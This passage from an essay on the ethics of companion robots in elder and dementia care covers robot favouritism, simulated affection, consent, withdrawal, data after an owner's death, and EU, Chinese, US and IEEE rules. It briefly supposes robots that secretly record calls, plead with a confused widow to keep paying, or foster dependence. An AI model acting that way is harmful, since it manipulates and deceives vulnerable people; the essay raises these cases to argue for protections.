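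Bertolini and Arian (2020), in *Do robots care?*, argue that robots can simulate a meaningful relationship but cannot establish one, and that human dignity can limit what people may choose, even for themselves. But it would be strange to protect Margaret's dignity by overruling her about what she keeps in her own living room. Their view is more convincing where a care service offers a robot instead of a carer. If the only alternative is being alone, a person's agreement doesn't show that she is content with a robot. Sparrow and Sparrow similarly think older people should choose between robots and realistic alternatives, including a human carer for less time.

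Margaret's knowledge protects her less well against exploitation. She might pay an unreasonable fee to keep the robot, or feel guilty about leaving it alone for a weekend even though she knows she has no reason to. John Danaher, who defends the possibility of friendship with robots, thinks that false signs of feeling are usually not a serious wrong. He is more concerned about robots that conceal what they are doing, which he regards as a kind of betrayal. Margaret might not mind that the robot raises its arms without feeling anything, but she would probably be furious if it secretly recorded her phone calls.

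Letting Margaret enjoy the robot's apparent fondness doesn't wrong her. It would be wrong to hide things that might change her mind about keeping it, such as who can see its data or what happens to its memories if she stops paying.

### A man who thinks it misses him

Arthur has advanced dementia and lives in a care home, where staff have given him a similar robot. He believes that it misses him whenever he leaves the room. Almost the opposite is true, because his score falls while he is away, which makes the robot less likely to approach him. On good days he hurries back from breakfast, delighted that someone is waiting for him, but on bad days he refuses to go to lunch because he thinks the robot would be lonely.

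If staff told Arthur that the robot doesn't miss him, he would probably forget by the evening and might be upset each time he heard it. On his good days, it therefore seems kinder, and not disrespectful, to leave his belief alone.

Encouraging the belief is harder to defend. The Newcastle model, a British approach to truth-telling in dementia care, accepts lies in selected cases if staff use them cautiously and only in the person's interest. Some guidance is more lenient when the person brings up the subject, for instance by talking about a dead wife as if she were alive. If Arthur says the robot has missed him, a carer can answer, "You're fond of it, aren't you?", which is true and responds to what he feels. A carer who told him the robot was crying for him, just to get him back to his room quickly, would be exploiting his attachment much as Scheutz's hacker would.

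On good days, the arrangement meets Matthias's condition about best interests and probably the one about harm. It may not increase Arthur's autonomy, though it could if the robot gave him a reason to get up and walk about. It can't be transparent to him now, and although staff can be open with his family, that isn't the same as his own agreement.

On bad days, the belief harms Arthur. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar ask whether the developer, the care home or its workers should answer for a robot's emotional effects on people with dementia. The developer may share responsibility, but only the people around Arthur can see that he has missed lunch. They could take the robot away, but if he is attached to it, this could upset him more than missing the meal. Telling him that it is asleep might work, but that would be another small deception. They could also carry it to the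 dining room with him.

Sparrow would add that Arthur needs people who really are glad to see him, whether or not he can tell the difference. That doesn't require taking the robot away, but it does mean his daughter shouldn't treat his good days as a reason to visit less often.

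## What should makers, care homes and lawmakers do?

Margaret and Arthur could have the same model of robot, and a design that suits her could harm him. Makers can't know who will end up with each robot, so they have to leave some choices to the people who live and work with it.

### Should a robot have favourites?

A robot that lives with one person can prefer her without taking attention from anyone else, and she might enjoy seeing it come to prefer her over the months. In a shared lounge, the same program would make the robot spend most of its time with the residents who already pet it. Makers should therefore let owners switch the preference on or off, and deliver robots to care homes with it off.

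With the robot's preference for particular people turned off, Ruth would no longer feel chosen, and residents might tire sooner of a robot that greets everyone alike. A talking robot could still remember that Mr Hall likes his door open. A home that wants to try a robot with favourites could do so for a couple of months, provided it also asks the residents whom the robot passes over how they feel about it.

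If the preference is on, the maker should explain it in plain words, such as "It goes to whoever has spent the most time with it lately." This makes the robot seem less magical, but it warns Anna's family that she could lose first place during a hospital stay. The maker could also let them freeze her score while she is away. In the earlier example, Anna would then come home with 300 points instead of 69. Clara, with the same 30 minutes a day, would get close to 300 but never pass it. The family would have to know about the freeze, because otherwise they would mistake its effect for loyalty.

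### How affectionate should it be?

Julie Robillard, a neurology researcher at the University of British Columbia, works on what she calls emotional alignment, which means adjusting how much emotion a robot shows. She told UBC Magazine that she is looking for a "Goldilocks level", because people don't engage with a robot that shows too little emotion and may feel they can't live without one that shows too much. She wants to avoid dependence so that people can cope if the robot breaks or its maker stops supporting it.

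The right level of affection differs from person to person, and Robillard wants users themselves to say whether a robot is too close, just right or not close enough. That would work well for Margaret. But someone who has become dependent on a robot may well say that it isn't affectionate enough, so their family or carers should also look at what they have given up. If someone cancels visits, skips meals or gets upset whenever the robot is charging, it is probably showing too much affection, even if they like it.

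Henrik Skaug Sætra, who objected to Gunkel's view of relationships, told Science Norway that it might be appropriate to design assistance robots so that people don't become attached to them too easily. He thinks people become more attached to a machine the more human-like it is and the more it simulates emotions. With simple robots, people also wouldn't have to decide whether they owe the machine moral consideration.

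A robot that lifts or fetches loses almost nothing if it shows no affection, but affection is most of what the buyer of a companion robot pays for. The loss may be smaller for some people with dementia, since the switched-off Paro gave residents about as much pleasure as the working one. Making robots simpler won't necessarily prevent attachment either, as Sætra himself says that people become attached to very simple technology.

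A reasonable compromise is for robots to show little affection at first and let people ask for more. Makers should leave out behaviour that makes it hard to walk away, such as whimpering when someone leaves the room. Some owners like to feel missed and would lose that, but whimpering would give Arthur another reason to skip lunch.

### What should it say when someone asks "Do you love me?"

Talking robots often claim feelings without being asked. In The Indian Express' *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot*, ElliQ greets Jan Worrell with "I was worried they'd deliver me to the wrong house!" Makers could remove such lines without making the robot less useful.

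If someone asks a care robot whether it loves them, "yes" would be a claim that nobody has good reason to believe. "No, I'm only a machine" is unkind, and it might also be too certain if the robot has a language model, since theories of consciousness disagree about such systems. A better answer would be: "I'm a robot, so I can't promise you love as a person could. But I remember what you told me about your garden." The robot should say the second sentence only if it's true.

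Some people would find this answer disappointing, and a company whose robot gives it might lose customers to a competitor whose robot says yes. People may lose only a little comfort, though, because Rubin and colleagues found that they rate a machine lower mainly for claiming to share their feelings.

Arthur might ask the same question five times a day, so staff should be able to choose a reply for the robot that doesn't claim the robot has feelings, such as "You sound fond of me. Shall we see who's in the lounge?"

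A LOVOT can't answer the question, so whoever is nearby has to. Madeleine Ransom, a philosopher interviewed by UBC Magazine, suggests guidelines for dementia-care workers on helping patients understand that the robots are not real people. These would help a resident who is unsure and wants to know. They should also cover when staff should stop correcting someone like Arthur.

### Who decides when a person has dementia?

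Leineweber and colleagues write that nobody has developed relevant standards for using social robots in care settings. Homes therefore have to adapt the rules they use for other decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats each decision separately, so a resident who can't manage her money may still be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her room. If she can't, someone she has appointed as her attorney for health and welfare may decide. Otherwise, staff normally judge what is in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes and consulting the people close to her.

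Staff or relatives could ask a person in care whether she would mind a robot that seemed fond of her if she no longer knew it was a machine, and whom she would allow to see what it records. The best time to ask is while she can still imagine the situation.

A woman's earlier answer about whether she wants a care robot shouldn't settle the matter for good. She may have said "never" but be delighted by a robotic seal at 88, or have agreed to one but now push it away. A refusal today should count for more than an earlier yes, because taking away a robot she dislikes does her little harm. An earlier refusal is harder to set aside. Respecting it honours the values she held when she understood the question, but could deny her something she now enjoys.

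Care home staff have to watch how a resident reacts to the robot, especially in the early weeks, when Moyle and colleagues saw slightly more anger among residents with Paro. A home could review the robot's use after one, five and ten weeks, and again whenever the resident's dementia gets worse. It should make one member of staff responsible for this, or everyone may assume that someone else is watching.

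Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, argues that care workers need to know what to look for, because they will see the benefits and harms first-hand. She also reports that they fear having to train in unpaid hours. A home that buys a robot should also pay its staff for the time they spend training.

Research offers less guidance on the people who most need protection. MedPath's *Humanoid Robot vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness* describes a care-home trial of a humanoid robot called Grace. The researchers exclude anyone who can't consent and anyone with moderate to severe dementia, including people who score below 18 on a standard 30-point test of memory and thinking. This keeps people out of research they can't agree to, but the results won't show how someone like Arthur would react.

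### Introducing a shared robot and taking it away

A shared robot is easier to introduce, and later to remove, if staff call it "the home's robot" and never "your robot". Staff should let residents approach the robot instead of putting it in residents' laps, and should stay in the room at first. Lillian Hung, who studies the robots Kiwi and Mango, says in UBC's *How AI social robots could support people living with dementia* that a robot is there to "facilitate or mediate interactions" between people. It can hardly do that when it is alone with one resident.

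Hung also mentions that care-home staff worry about surveillance, so everyone in the building should know what the robot records and who can see it. A home could switch off the camera, as Hung and colleagues did, but a LOVOT could then hardly keep track of its favourites. Protecting privacy therefore partly conflicts with making the robot's preferences convincing.

Before a robot arrives, the home should plan how to withdraw it, since some residents may be distressed when it goes. Staff could shorten its visits over several weeks and fill the time with something else, preferably company. If a resident mainly likes to hold the robot, they might let her keep it after switching it off. That would be a bad idea if she believes the robot is alive, because she might think it has died.

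### Keeping robots from replacing visitors

Sætra expects care services to be tempted to replace some human contact with robots because people cost far more, even though they may do more good. In the focus groups behind HRI Value Compass' *Connectedness*, older people and other participants said that a robot should support people, not replace them.

A care home can check whether this is happening by recording how much human company residents get, apart from washing, feeding and other tasks. Suppose Walter gets 90 minutes a week before the robot comes and 60 minutes three months later. Visits might have fallen for everyone over the winter, so the home should compare him with residents who don't use the robot. If their average fell from 80 minutes to 75, the calculation is:

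*possible effect of the robot = (60 − 90) − (75 − 80) = −25 minutes a week*

One man's figures are weak evidence, because his daughter may have been ill. But if the same thing happened to most of the robot's users, the home should act, even if they all said they were content. Keeping such records takes staff time, and using the robot's sensors instead would confirm the fear of surveillance.

Public funders could go further and pay for companion robots only if a home maintains its hours of human company. Robillard argues that balancing benefits and risks is harder when nothing restrains a care home's profit motive, and she wants governments to regulate social robots more aggressively than they did the internet. Under this condition, homes couldn't recover the cost of a companion robot by saving on staff, so some wouldn't buy one. Robots that lift or fetch could still free up staff time for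 residents.

### When the company, the money or the owner is gone

Jibo was a talking robot about a foot tall with a round screen for a face. When its maker's business collapsed, the robot told owners that its servers would shut down, according to TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?*. Christal White, an owner in Texas, had found Jibo annoying and was planning to move it to a spare bedroom, but she said the news broke her heart.

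An adult like White can cope with hearing this from the robot, but a person with dementia might think a friend was announcing its own death. The company should tell a relative or carer first and let them choose what to say. Six months' notice would give a care home time to end the robot's visits gradually.

A failing company may be unable to afford to keep its servers running for six months, so it would need to set money aside when it sells each robot. If servers cost $5 a month per robot, six months would come to $30, a small amount compared with the robot's price of hundreds or thousands of dollars. Makers could also design robots that keep their basic behaviour without a server. A robotic seal could still respond to touch, but a small device might lose the language model that makes it good company.

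Funding for a robot can run out even while its maker is still in business. A regional non-profit gave Worrell her ElliQ and paid the subscription of about $700 a year as part of a pilot programme. Organisers of such programmes should tell people at the start what will happen when the programme ends, and preferably budget for those who want to keep the robot.

Owners should also be able to take the robot's memory with them. A file of conversations is easy to export but won't make a new robot behave like the old one. The new robot would have to read the old one's scores and notes, so it would need to come from the same maker or use a format that rival companies share. The exported data might also include other people's faces and secrets, so an owner shouldn't automatically receive everything.

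It is less clear what should happen to a robot when its owner dies. Clara Xie, a computer science student doing research at the University of Manitoba, is running a study with older people on what to do with such robots and the personal data they store. "We don't know the answers," she told Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*. Asking older people is a good start, because owners and their families may want different things. A daughter might treasure a robot that still behaves as it did with her mother, but the mother may have told it things she never told her daughter.

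When an owner dies, the maker could let the family keep the robot and its contact scores but erase the conversations unless the owner had chosen to pass them on. Some families would then lose stories they would have loved to hear. The owner should make this choice when setting up the robot and be able to change it later. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation leaves dead people's data to national law.

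### The European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm (DLA Piper, 2025). *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of AI that targets older people with deceptive offers and scams.

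The ban can apply to physical robots. A robot that raises its arms for a hug clearly doesn't break it, but a robot might break it if it pleaded with a confused widow not to cancel her subscription and she went without heating to keep paying for it.

Article 5(1)(a), a neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, doesn't single out older people. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it can protect people who know that a system is trying to influence them but can't resist. Margaret could therefore still be protected even though she understands her robot. But under the guidelines, regulators should interpret these bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

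Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, although a new regulation postponed other parts of the Act. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on this duty in July, and Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems covered.

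Some care home residents can't tell that a furry robot is a machine, though most buyers can. Under the draft guidelines, deciding what is "obvious" includes considering whether the users may include older or disabled people, according to the law firm Covington. TrustArc says the final version also calls for special consideration of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

This duty covers only part of the problem, because a robot can announce that it is an AI system and then behave as if it had missed someone all day. Margaret already knows that the robot is an AI system, and Arthur would forget the announcement.

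The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems won't apply to AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?*. The Act doesn't currently classify AI companions as high-risk, though some members of the European Parliament want it to.

### China

China's rules deal more directly with emotional bonds. Its interim measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. The articles, which the law firm City-Yuwa has published in a full Japanese translation, include these duties:

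- Providers must not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer.
- They must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.
- They must let users leave easily, and must not prolong the conversation to keep them.
- They must let users copy and delete their past conversations.
- They must give notice before ending a service, though the measures set no minimum period.

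For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently and respond to requests for help. The measures also encourage companionship services for older people. An earlier draft would have barred providers from imitating an older user's relatives, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, but the final text contains no such ban. A service may therefore be able to imitate a widow's late husband, which could comfort her or badly confuse her.

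The measures don't mention robots. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) discuss companion robots as one form of such AI and note that no single set of rules fully covers the ethical risks of a lifelike robot for older people. Such a robot might also need an ethics review by outside experts. A talking robot like ElliQ would probably fall under the measures if someone offered it in China. LOVOT probably wouldn't, because it behaves like a pet rather than imitating a person.

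Age is also a crude guide to who needs help. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), two legal scholars, criticise the measures for classifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose also considering people's mental condition. Margaret would then need fewer warnings than Arthur, and a man of 58 with early dementia could get protection too. But the provider would have to learn users' diagnoses, which many users would rather keep private.

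On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the standard would limit emotional companionship and forbid robots from encouraging dependence. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it was on, and users could turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Anyone scrapping a robot would have to erase its data permanently, so an owner who wanted to keep its memories would need to copy them first.

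This is only a plan to write a standard. Public comment runs until 9 December, and 72news.ru, a Russian news site, reports that the ministry has allowed 18 months for drafting. The standard would cover only humanoids, leaving out the furry robots that care homes are more likely to have. The one-touch switch could also confuse people with dementia. If a carer pressed it, Arthur might think his friend had suddenly turned cold towards him.

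Two days earlier, the science ministry had issued guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. According to GeekWeek's *Chiny zakazują miłości do robotów. Koniec wirtualnych romansów z maszynami* (2026), the guidelines say developers of long-term companions should assess the risk of attachment and how hard it would be to end the relationship, and shouldn't treat a strong emotional bond or long hours of use as a sign of success. Changing how success is measured could do more than a warning label, because engineers tend to build whatever their company measures. But a robot that nobody uses helps nobody, so companies would still need some other measure, such as whether users see more of their friends.

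### New York, California and the IEEE

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding when users express thoughts of suicide. In New York, the system must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the system for a human, and adds protections for children.

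Neither law is limited to software on a screen. California exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response, which suggests that the law can cover a talking companion robot. New York's definition includes systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a personal dialogue. ElliQ, which the state has given to older residents, seems close to that description. LOVOT falls outside both laws because it doesn't use language.

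Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared the two American laws with a draft of the Chinese measures and thinks they rest on different views of the user. The American laws let people decide how close to get to a machine and intervene only to prevent extremes such as suicide. China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their other relationships. Margaret would probably be happier under the American approach, while Arthur needs something more like the Chinese one.

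IEEE 7014, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2024, gives ethical guidance on systems that detect or simulate emotions. It can apply to robots of any shape, but it is voluntary. A care home could make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, but might then have fewer robots to choose from.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover physical robots? | Does it address favourites? |
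|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | In force | Yes, if they use AI | No, unless the display led to significant harm |
| EU duty to disclose AI | In force | Yes, if they use AI | No |
| China's interim measures | In force | Talking robots, probably | No, unless it encouraged dependence |
| China's humanoid standard | Proposed | Humanoids only | Not in the proposal |
| New York's companion law | In force | Talking robots, probably | No |
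| California's SB 243 | In force | Talking robots, probably | No |
| IEEE 7014 | Published, voluntary | Yes | Only as part of simulated emotion in general |

Lawmakers could require makers to state how a robot chooses whom to approach and to provide a way to switch off its preference for particular people. This would cost makers little and let care homes compare robots before buying one. A ban on robots with favourites would be too blunt, since it would take away something Margaret enjoys and understands. Requiring makers to give notice before a service stops and to hand over the robot's memory would cost more, and might keep some small companies out of the market. This would still be worthwhile for robots sold as long-term companions, because their owners have the most to lose when the service stops.
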